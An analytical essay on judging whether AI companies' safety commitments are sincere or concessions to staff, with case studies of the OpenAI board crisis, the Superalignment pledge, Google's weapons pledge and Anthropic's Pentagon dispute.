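| **Paid later** | Instalment costs, such as letting outsiders verify its work year after year | Tied hands, such as a public promise to test models, which hurts the company's reputation if it breaks the promise |

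In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) also ran experiments on how credible people found each type. All four raised credibility when the cost was high, but at low cost, only reducible costs did better than a costless signal. These experiments measured observers' beliefs, which can be wrong.

Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. The CSET report counted this as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue it could not recover. The report gave less weight to the long safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-4, because the rush that followed ChatGPT's release had overshadowed it. (A co-author of the report sat on OpenAI's board, and the comparison led to a quarrel there.) Outsiders can learn as much from what a company does without meaning to send a signal as from what it does to reassure people.

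Heavy spending on safety doesn't always prove sincerity, though. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk costs would be a poor way to do this, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one, so it would incur them too. Likewise, a company that privately meant to race might fund a lot of safety research to keep lawmakers and recruits happy.

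Signalling theory is good for telling sincere senders from insincere ones, but a company with factions poses a further difficulty, because giving in to staff also has a real cost. Suppose that a delay would cost $200 million and that the leaders see no safety benefit in it. They think refusing carries a 30 percent chance of losing a research team whose departure would cost $1 billion. Refusing therefore has an expected cost of $300 million, so they agree to the delay. An outsider would think the company had given up $200 million for safety, although its leaders chose the delay because it lowered their expected losses by $100 million.

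### Four tests

If a company held a position before anyone inside it pressed for that position, the pressure can't have produced it. This timing test requires a specific, dated demand, such as a staff letter, because general discontent is almost always present. Stanford Social Innovation Review cites a 2019 survey by the public relations firm Weber Shandwick in which 38 percent of employees at medium-size and large firms said they had spoken up to support or criticise their employer's actions on a controversial social issue. An analyst looking for a complaint that predates a given statement will probably find one. The analyst could also wrongly conclude that a company wasn't responding to staff because it spoke first, when its managers had guessed what staff were about to ask for.

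The more a company gave up for safety, beyond what it would have lost by refusing its staff, the stronger the evidence of a settled preference. Outsiders can rarely estimate the loss from refusing, but they can look for restraint that required a large sacrifice when few employees were demanding it, since fear of resignations can't explain that. Money spent on something the staff had loudly requested is weaker evidence, even if the sum is larger.

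A safety position is less likely to be a concession to staff if it also appears in lobbying, legal filings and messages between executives. Staff have more influence over a blog post than over a share prospectus or a lobbyist's instructions. A muted tone in a filing is weak evidence of a concession. A contradiction is stronger evidence, such as when a company urges regulation in an essay while its lobbyists oppose a bill that would impose it.

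Even then, a company with no internal disagreement might contradict itself by telling each audience what it wants to hear. And consistent public statements may only mean that the disagreement has moved elsewhere. LSE's *Stakeholder activism can have a big influence on corporate political donations* (2022) warns that when employees and customers attack companies' visible efforts to gain political influence, those efforts could "go dark".

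**Survival.** The last test is whether the position lasts after the people who pressed for it leave. Companies are subject to the same "type shift" problem that Patell and Guest describe for states. Standard signalling models assume that a sender's character stays fixed, but the people who decide for a state or a company can be replaced or change their minds, so a signal that was honest when sent may stop being reliable.

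After safety staff leave, it is better to look at whether a company's policies survive than whether its statements do, since a company whose statements don't guide its actions would keep making them anyway. Policies can also survive without a settled preference, for instance because a state law now requires them or because the company replaced the people who left with others who think alike. This test is slow because it may take a year or more before a company faces a decision in which keeping an old promise is expensive.

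### A likelihood example

None of these tests is conclusive, so it helps to treat each result as evidence that makes a settled preference more or less likely. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to have a real preference for caution or to have leaders who are merely giving in to pressure. The company then publishes a cautious essay. If companies with a real preference publish such essays 90 percent of the time, and companies under mere pressure do so 60 percent of the time, the essay is 1.5 times as likely under a real preference. The observer's odds of a real preference therefore rise from even to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 percent. A delay that costs the company money is rarer in both cases but is much stronger evidence of a real preference.

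| Evidence | If the preference is real | If there is only pressure | Ratio | Probability of a real preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious essay | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Costly delay | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| Both, if independent | 27% | 3% | 9 | 90% |

The delay and the essay may well not be independent evidence. If every company that delays a model also publishes an essay explaining it, the essay adds nothing for an observer who already knows about the delay, and the probability stays at 86 percent. The starting probability also matters, since someone who began at 20 percent would reach only 69 percent after seeing both.

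An on-time release is much weaker evidence than a delay. A company with a real preference still releases on time 70 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for one under mere pressure, so an observer who starts at even odds should lower the probability of a real preference only to 42 percent. Critics who treat every on-time release as proof of insincerity are overstating their case.

The result in the example depends mostly on the 5 percent figure, which rests on the assumption that staff can hardly ever force a costly delay on leaders who don't want one. If staff threats to leave were strong enough to raise that figure to 15 percent, the ratio would fall from 6 to 2, and a delay would raise the observer's confidence to 67 percent instead of 86.

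### What confounds the tests

The same incident can prompt both staff and leaders to act. If a model does something alarming during testing, employees may write a letter one week and executives may announce a pause the next, and the pause will look like a response to the letter. A delay after an incident is also weaker evidence, because almost any company might order one. If a company with a real preference had a 60 percent chance of delaying and a company merely under pressure had a 40 percent chance, the delay would be no stronger evidence than the essay in the example above. A partial remedy is to check how the company responded to earlier incidents when its staff did not speak up.

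A chief executive who agrees with the safety researchers may welcome their protest, or quietly encourage it, because it helps in an argument with the board or investors. Research on business in general gives some reason to think leaders' convictions affect what companies do. *Political Ideologies of CEOs* proposes that liberal chief executives emphasise corporate social responsibility more than conservative ones do, that the difference grows with an executive's power, and that liberals maintain it even when recent financial results are poor. If safety works similarly, a company's restraint could depend on its chief executive, in which case it would continue even if the whole research team left, but not if the chief executive were replaced.

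Leaders may also have hired the staff for their views, or drawn them in with responsible practices, as Amodei says Anthropic did. When these employees press for caution, they want what the founders wanted when they hired them, so it is hard to say who is conceding to whom. Gupta and Briscoe, in *Organizational Political Ideology and Corporate Openness to Social Activism*, propose that liberal-leaning firms concede to protesters more readily because their decision-makers more easily accept that the firm's activities are connected to the protesters' complaint. On that account, a firm's concession is partly a sign that it already half agreed with the demand.

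A safety statement may also be public relations aimed at lawmakers and investors. The worked example can include this third possibility, with all three equally likely at the start. If a company doing public relations would publish a cautious essay 90 percent of the time, as would one with a real preference, the essay lowers the probability of mere staff pressure from 33 to 25 percent. The other two explanations remain tied at 37.5 percent each, so ruling out a concession to staff wouldn't establish that the company is sincere.

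Finally, most of what outsiders learn about internal arguments comes from people who lost them. An employee whose objection stopped a release has little reason to call a journalist. If staff won half of their disputes but were eight times as likely to talk about the ones they lost, the public would hear of eight defeats for every victory. Even authentic leaked messages can therefore give a false idea of how often safety staff get their way.

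### Employee influence in other industries

Researchers have studied employee influence at hundreds of large companies, mostly on social and political questions. Much of this work concerns gay and transgender rights, where companies' positions changed quickly and left a public record.

*Why Do Corporations Engage in LGBT Rights Activism?* (Maks-Solomon and Drewry, 2020) examined whether companies with LGBT employee groups were more likely to support LGBT rights publicly, using every supportive public statement made by the 500 largest publicly traded American corporations from 2011 to 2017. It found robust evidence that these groups persuaded managers to take public positions, but only in highly educated workforces, and concluded that market, political and social forces could not fully explain the statements. However, the study is observational, and Maks-Solomon and Drewry call it exploratory.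 Sympathetic managers may both tolerate an employee group and make supportive statements, so the group could get credit for a position the company would have taken anyway.

The study also found that the groups used political, social and especially market-based arguments to win managers over. This makes it hard to classify a corporate position by the reasons the company gives, since a statement that cites recruitment and customers may have begun with employees who cared about neither.

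Companies can make public statements without changing what they do, so studies of conduct are more useful. In *Red, blue, and purple firms*, Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017) measured the politics of each Fortune 500 company's workforce from employees' personal donations to the two main American parties. According to their summary for LSE, they matched donation records from 1998 to 2012 to the donors' employers and compared the results with three measures of conduct: a rating of social performance used by investors, the percentage of women in top management, and whether the company's health coverage included same-sex partners. Companies with liberal-leaning employees tended to do better on all three, even after the researchers accounted for the chief executive's politics.

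The relationship was stronger when such conduct was rare in the industry, when the company depended heavily on skilled people, and when the chief executive had served a long time. The paper suggests that long-serving executives come to appreciate the beliefs of their workforce, while new ones may try to change things. Another possible explanation is that long-serving executives have had time to hire people with similar beliefs.

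The sociologist Mary Bernstein and two collaborators reviewed data on policies such as domestic partner benefits and health insurance at hundreds of corporations, law firms and nonprofits. According to UConn Today's *LGBT Advocacy Within Companies Works*, they found that employee activism often changed company policies, even before governments required it.

Newer studies examine the changes to political giving that many companies announced after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Li and DiSalvo (2023), in *Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?*, found that companies whose employees, customers and shareholders leaned more Democratic were more likely to publicly refuse to fund the Republicans who had objected to the election result. Few of those people had any formal say in the donations. Companies' government relations specialists generally control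 their political action committees, which donate to candidates. But Political Violence at Glance's *Will Big Business Protect Democracy?* (2022) points out that the committees rely on employees for fundraising, and that staff can also leave.

Companies' donations seem to have matched their statements to some extent. Meli and Gawehns, in *Guardians of Democracy?*, found that politicians who had supported the false claims of a stolen election received less in total from Fortune 500 committees in 2021. They attribute this to companies balancing their economic interests against demands from employees and others. But the attack was the sort of incident that alarms executives as well as staff, and a fall in total donations can't show which group caused it.

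Agreement between managers and employees may matter more than pressure from either group. Kellogg Insight's *What Drives Corporate Activism* reports that companies were more likely to sign open letters on political issues when top managers and ordinary employees shared an ideology. In a company like that, a safety statement may not involve any concession to staff.

### What carries over to AI companies

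AI companies resemble the firms in which employees had the most influence. They have highly educated workforces and depend on scarce skills, and Altman and Amodei have led their companies for years. The research also supports the worked example's assumption that a cautious essay would be fairly likely even if internal pressure were the only reason for it, because public statements are among the concessions employees seem able to win.

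The evidence from health coverage for same-sex partners is much less informative about delays. Extending that coverage costs a large company little and doesn't slow its main product, whereas postponing a frontier model may let a rival take the lead. Many AI employees also own shares, so they bear part of the cost of the restraint they ask for. The finding that employees' beliefs matter most where a practice is rare suggests looking more at unusual measures, such as a unilateral pause, than at safety frameworks, which all the leading companies now publish.

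Evidence about AI companies has to come from following particular decisions closely, with dates and names, because three companies are too few for a regression. Party donations would be a poor measure of opinion inside a company, since two engineers who vote the same way can disagree completely about how fast to build.

The biggest difference is that AI safety staff are often the people who discover the danger. An LGBT employee group can tell managers what its members want and what customers might think, but a team that tests models can show executives a result they have never seen. If the executives change their minds because of it, the staff have persuaded them, and the new position is neither a concession nor something the company wanted all along. It may look like a concession at first, because staff pressed for it, but executives who were persuaded should be more likely to keep to it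 after those employees have left and it has become expensive.

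## OpenAI in 2023 and 2024: the board crisis and the Superalignment pledge

Employees who pressure an AI company don't always want it to be more careful. In November 2023, almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed, and the board did so within days. Six months later, the two leaders of Superalignment, OpenAI's most ambitious safety team, left, and the company disbanded the team.

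### The board removes Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed CEO Sam Altman. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four directors remained: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET. All but Sutskever were independent directors with no equity in the company. The board also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he quit within hours, as Giles reported in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (2023).

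*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET report that Toner co-wrote, gave Anthropic more credit for holding back Claude than it gave OpenAI for the safety document published with GPT-4. According to a press summary that the essayist Gwern lists near a link to the report, Altman had confronted a board member over a research paper that discussed the company, and directors had disagreed for months about who should fill empty board seats. Toner's role was to judge OpenAI's conduct independently, so the quarrel was partly about how much independence Altman would accept. A chief executive might still reasonably object when a director publicly compares the company unfavourably with a rival.

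More of the board's reasoning became public in the spring of 2026, when a jury heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, over its turn towards profit. Sutskever had prepared a report for the other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). It also accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work. The report was 52 pages long, and he and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

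McCauley testified that the directors worried about Altman's resistance to oversight, about lies, and about complaints from senior staff. She also alleged that Altman had misled people about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which relays a Business Insider report. In the same report, Toner said ChatGPT's safety was not the board's primary worry. Musk lost because he sued too late, according to FeedBagel's *Musk v. Altman trial closing arguments reveal weak case*, so the verdict did not settle whether these accusations were true.

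The testimony describes directors who felt unable to supervise a chief executive they didn't believe. This bears on safety because a board can't stop a release if it has been misinformed about it. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever also disagreed about how quickly to commercialise AI (Fortune, 2023). But none of this testimony describes a plan to delay a particular model, so the dismissal is weak evidence that the board wanted to slow development.

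### Why 747 employees signed

After a weekend of failed talks, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. In a letter that began circulating on Monday, employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanded that they resign and reinstate Altman, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. If not, they wrote, they "may choose to" resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had promised jobs for all of them. About 500 people signed at first. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97 percent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

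Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board. Hetzner (2023) credited Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff with forcing the board to yield, in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*. Some investors also considered writing their OpenAI shares down to zero, apparently to push the directors out, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

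Employees had a large financial reason to sign. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors at an $86 billion valuation, and another article in Fortune (2023) described that sale as "as good as dead" without Altman. The same article said a venture capital firm was understood to have helped draft the letter. One employee conceded that Altman was "not the best CEO" but said "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Some employees later said the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, and others said they had felt pressure to sign, according to a report relayed by Wccftech.

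Signing made financial sense even for someone who doubted Altman. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee's shares were worth $2 million if Altman returned and nothing otherwise, and that one more signature raised the chance of his return by 0.1 percentage points. Signing would be worth $2,000 to that employee. It also committed them to very little, since the letter said only that the signatories "may" leave. Refusing could have been awkward in a company where only 23 people hadn't signed.

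Employees could have signed the letter out of loyalty or out of distrust of the board. "Everyone at @OpenAI is united," wrote Noam Brown, a research scientist, in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The directors had barely explained themselves, and within two days they had replaced Murati, their first choice as interim chief executive. Employees also alleged in the letter that the directors had told executives that allowing OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit set up to make AI benefit humanity could defend that position, but employees had reason to hear it as indifference to their work and jobs. McCauley testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup," Piedmont Exedra reported.

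Some people signed out of concern for safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, told the jury she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a Business Insider report reposted by Sarkariforms. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed and later called his reversal "a Hail Mary" to keep the company from falling apart. Murati signed too, although she testified in 2026 that Altman had been "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

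Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* interprets the revolt as the vast majority of employees choosing an ordinary startup over slow, cautious development. That is probably true of many of them, but employees deciding whether to sign the letter had to choose between Altman's return and the company's likely collapse. Someone who wanted slower development could still prefer Altman's return, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees wanted OpenAI to be more careful.

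The board crisis shows that employees' bargaining power does not necessarily push a company to be safer. The independent directors held no shares, which freed them to put the mission first, but they needed employees and investors who had a great deal to lose. In Hirschman's terms, the threat of exit made the employees' voice overwhelming, and they used it to defeat the only body with the authority to overrule the chief executive.

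### The promise of a fifth of the computing power

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had made one of the most specific safety promises of any AI company. *Introducing Superalignment*, posted on July 5, 2023, announced a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. The company promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

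The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. On the day of the announcement, Leike said that 20 percent "is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023).

Leike and Sutskever are the post's listed authors, so the people who would receive the resources wrote the public promise. The post also invited researchers to apply. The promise could therefore have been what Cyert and March called a side payment, here a commitment that helped OpenAI keep and attract safety researchers. It could equally have expressed what Altman and the other leaders wanted at the time.

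Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI had never delivered the promised computing power, citing six sources familiar with the team. The team had to rely on the company's regular computing budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and received far less than 20 percent. When it asked for more between reviews, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to OODA Loop, a team member separately said that the company often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

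The promise was so loosely worded that it is hard to say when OpenAI would have broken it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. To see how much this matters, call the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 100 units. By May 2024, ten months later, the team should have received:

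| Reading of the promise | Units due after ten months |
|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 16.7 |
| 5 units every year | 4.2 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 0.8 |

So a team that had received far less than 20 percent after ten months might still have been on schedule. The post also said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, which would let the company count computing that other teams used. The repeated refusals are better evidence against OpenAI than the missing 20 percent, because they show what managers chose when safety research competed with other work. But Kahn's sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check how much computing any team received.

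The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it grew worse after the November crisis. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning. If the five are right, the promise weakened after the team lost the person who had defended it, as the coalition model predicts. If the problems were there from the beginning, OpenAI's budget never matched its words, which looks more like decoupling.

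### The team's leaders leave

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024 and said he was confident that OpenAI would make AGI "both safe and beneficial". Leike, who had at first posted only "I resigned", explained on May 17 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" and said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company.

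Sutskever may have meant what he said in his farewell, or he may have wanted to leave quietly after a failed attempt to remove the chief executive. Two years later he testified that the Superalignment team had been doing "the most important work for the long term", which suggests he had not lost interest in it. Leike's account is more useful because he named a specific grievance, and Kahn's sources supported it.

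Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and replied that OpenAI must "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to control future ones. A company that sincerely cared about safety could prefer this, since researchers learn a lot from existing systems. But testing a model before release also helps OpenAI sell it, so this preference is weaker evidence of what the company would sacrifice for safety.

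The pledge is weak evidence that OpenAI would make sacrifices for safety, because the company apparently stopped short once keeping it meant taking computing power from other projects. In CSET's terms, the pledge was a tied-hands signal, a public commitment that works only if outsiders can tell when the sender breaks it. Outsiders found out through leaks and resignations, after the Superalignment team had already lost the dispute over computing power.

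The pledge also fails the survival test, because OpenAI closed the team within days of its leaders' departure. It looks inconsistent too, since the company told the public the work was urgent while its managers turned down the team's requests.

Timing is less conclusive. No dated staff demand is known from before the pledge, so there is little reason to think leaders made it to quiet a protest. Leike stayed for ten months afterwards and blamed the conditions of the work when he left, so his exit followed the failure to support the team rather than the pledge itself. The pledge was probably a sincere priority for the people who wrote it that the rest of the leadership supported only while it required little sacrifice.

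### The exit agreements

Kahn's sources asked for anonymity partly because they feared losing their shares in OpenAI. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox had revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was likely worth millions of dollars.

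According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, and wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published company documents that complicated this account. Business Insider reported that one, dated April 10, 2023, carried Altman's signature, though that doesn't prove he read every clause. But a termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, plainly told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose the shares. In a message quoted by Hasnain, Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

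In a court declaration the following year, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he had been at OpenAI when Altman apologised.

OpenAI promised to correct its paperwork and emailed some former employees to release them from the ban on criticism. Few of them publicly confirmed their release, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, so it was unclear how many were still bound. Outsiders who had taken the silence of earlier leavers as a sign of contentment had relied on weak evidence, because the ban could also explain that silence.

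Staff pressure seems to have worked much faster here than it had for the Superalignment team. Piper's report caused a "firestorm" inside the company, according to the follow-up article reposted by North County Cruisers. The threat affected every employee with vested shares, whereas a shortage of computing power affected one team. OpenAI also gave up little by dropping the threat, since by its own account it had never carried it out.

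### The right to warn and the staff who left

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that, without effective regulation, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks came from conduct that was still legal.

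The letter asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not ban criticism over risks or punish it by withholding equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would support open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against someone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

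All four current OpenAI employees who signed the June 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" withheld their names. Seven months earlier, 747 of their colleagues had signed a letter attacking the board. The difference doesn't measure support for either cause, since the 2023 signers had the backing of top executives and a job offer, while the 2024 signers risked their careers with neither.

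A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI announced that it had begun training its next frontier model and had formed a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors, according to VentureBeat. The committee gave directors a formal role in safety decisions, but a committee of directors isn't the independent channel proposed in the letter.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April and signed the letter, estimated that only about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained by August. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named several who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo thought they were "individually giving up" and had not coordinated their exits. He also said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about risk. If he was right, the people who wrote the company's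 safety statements were changing at the same time as its safety teams.

The estimate comes from a critic who had left the company, and it depends on whom one counts as working on AGI safety. Still, the loss is large. If annual turnover were normally 15 percent, a group of 30 would lose four or five people in a year, not 14 in less than a year. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons, and he acknowledged that some former Superalignment researchers were doing similar work on other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

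At the end of 2024, OpenAI told Campbell that it was dissolving her team too. It offered the members other jobs in the company, but about half left.

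## Military use: Google's weapons pledge and the 2026 Pentagon contracts

OpenAI's researchers lost the dispute over the Superalignment pledge within a year. Google's employees had won a longer-lasting commitment in 2018, when a protest over one military contract led the company to rule out AI for weapons. Google kept that promise in its published principles for more than six years, then deleted it. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to drop their own limits on military use, and employees at Google and OpenAI protested again.

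### The protest against Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. The deal was part of a push by Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The technology site Gizmodo revealed the work in March 2018, according to Gray's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018).

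Employees wrote in a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". By April 4 more than 3,100 had signed the letter, including dozens of senior engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). Signatures eventually reached about 4,000, and a dozen people resigned, as Castelino (2018) reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*. Resignations were few compared with signatures, so if fear of losing staff influenced Google's managers, it was mostly fear of further resignations.

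On June 1 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Google would keep working on Maven until then, and it did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts, according to The Intercept (2018). Six days later Pichai published AI principles that went further. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", Google ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

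On the timing test, this looks like a concession to staff. Employees made a specific, dated demand, and within two months management gave up a contract it had signed nine months earlier. Google probably gave up something valuable, since other technology giants had wanted the Maven work, according to The Intercept (2019). The effect went beyond Google's statements, since the protest also made the company wary of any project for the American defence industry, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

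Pichai may also have come to agree with the protesters. In that case, the promise should have survived once the pressure faded.

### Google deletes the promise

On February 4, 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the whole passage on applications it would not pursue (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). The same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice president, published a blog post describing a "global competition" for leadership in AI and a complicated geopolitical landscape (Fortune, 2025). They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. The post did not mention the promises Google was dropping, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025).

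Tech.co's *Google Goes Back on Promise to Not Use AI in Weapons* described alarm among Google's staff. Two weeks later, Senator Markey's office (2025) complained in a letter to Pichai that the revision raised more questions than it answered, but Google did not restore the weapons pledge in response to either.

The geopolitical argument may have been sincere, but it was not new. By early 2019 a Pentagon advisory board had compared the race to adopt AI with the race for nuclear weapons. Hassabis and Manyika could reply that the rivalry had since become more serious and AI far more useful to armies. That would justify helping a democratic government with weapons, but it is a poor reason to drop the promise about surveillance, because a government that respects human rights should not need surveillance that violates international norms.

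Pichai ran Google in both years, so a new chief executive can't explain the reversal. Google deleted the passage a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, and it may have wanted to please the new administration. But its relations with the Pentagon had started to improve much earlier. The senator's letter cites a 2021 Wired article, published while Joe Biden was president, about Google warming to the Pentagon three years after the Maven protest.

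Google also had commercial reasons. Amazon and Microsoft had not made the same promise, and AI companies were starting to win large defence contracts. In June 2025, OpenAI won one worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), and Anthropic won a similar one a month later.

Google's pledge failed the survival test, but only after nearly seven years. An observer applying the test in 2020 would have concluded that the pledge passed, because Google did not yet have a strong enough incentive to drop it. Writing the pledge into company policy made the reversal visible but did not prevent it, because Google had written the principles alone and could change them without anyone else's consent.

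### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the policy had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government did not dispute these facts, which come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

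In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December, Amodei argued over them by email with Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary. On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

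Amodei refused on February 26, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected on principle to surveillance of Americans, because the government can legally buy records of their movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to run them. Anthropic could therefore drop the second limit when the technology improved without contradicting itself.

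On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later and confirmed it in a letter that reached the company on March 4.

**Does fear of staff explain the refusal?** Anthropic's limits were in its military usage policy before the dispute began, and there is no known staff letter or resignation threat that could have forced Amodei to defend them. Leaders and staff appear to have agreed. Amodei may also have known, without being told, how researchers would react if he backed down.

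Under the cost test, Anthropic's refusal is good evidence of a coherent preference. The company told the court that the full designation could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". To use invented numbers, if its leaders saw a 40 percent chance before refusing that Hegseth would carry out his threat, and expected that to cost $3 billion, the refusal had an expected cost of $1.2 billion. Fear of resignations could explain the refusal only if they expected agreement to cost even more in lost staff. That is possible because the company's researchers are so valuable, but the revolt would have to be much larger than anyone had threatened.

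Anthropic itself estimated the loss in the billions, in a lawsuit where a large figure helped its case. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic based its estimate on every restriction standing, including Hegseth's ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company. Some of the loss did occur. According to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September.

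The refusal also brought Claude a surge of new users, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. But Anthropic's military policy already included the limits when few members of the public knew about them, and Amodei could not have counted on new customers to make up for losing the government and its contractors.

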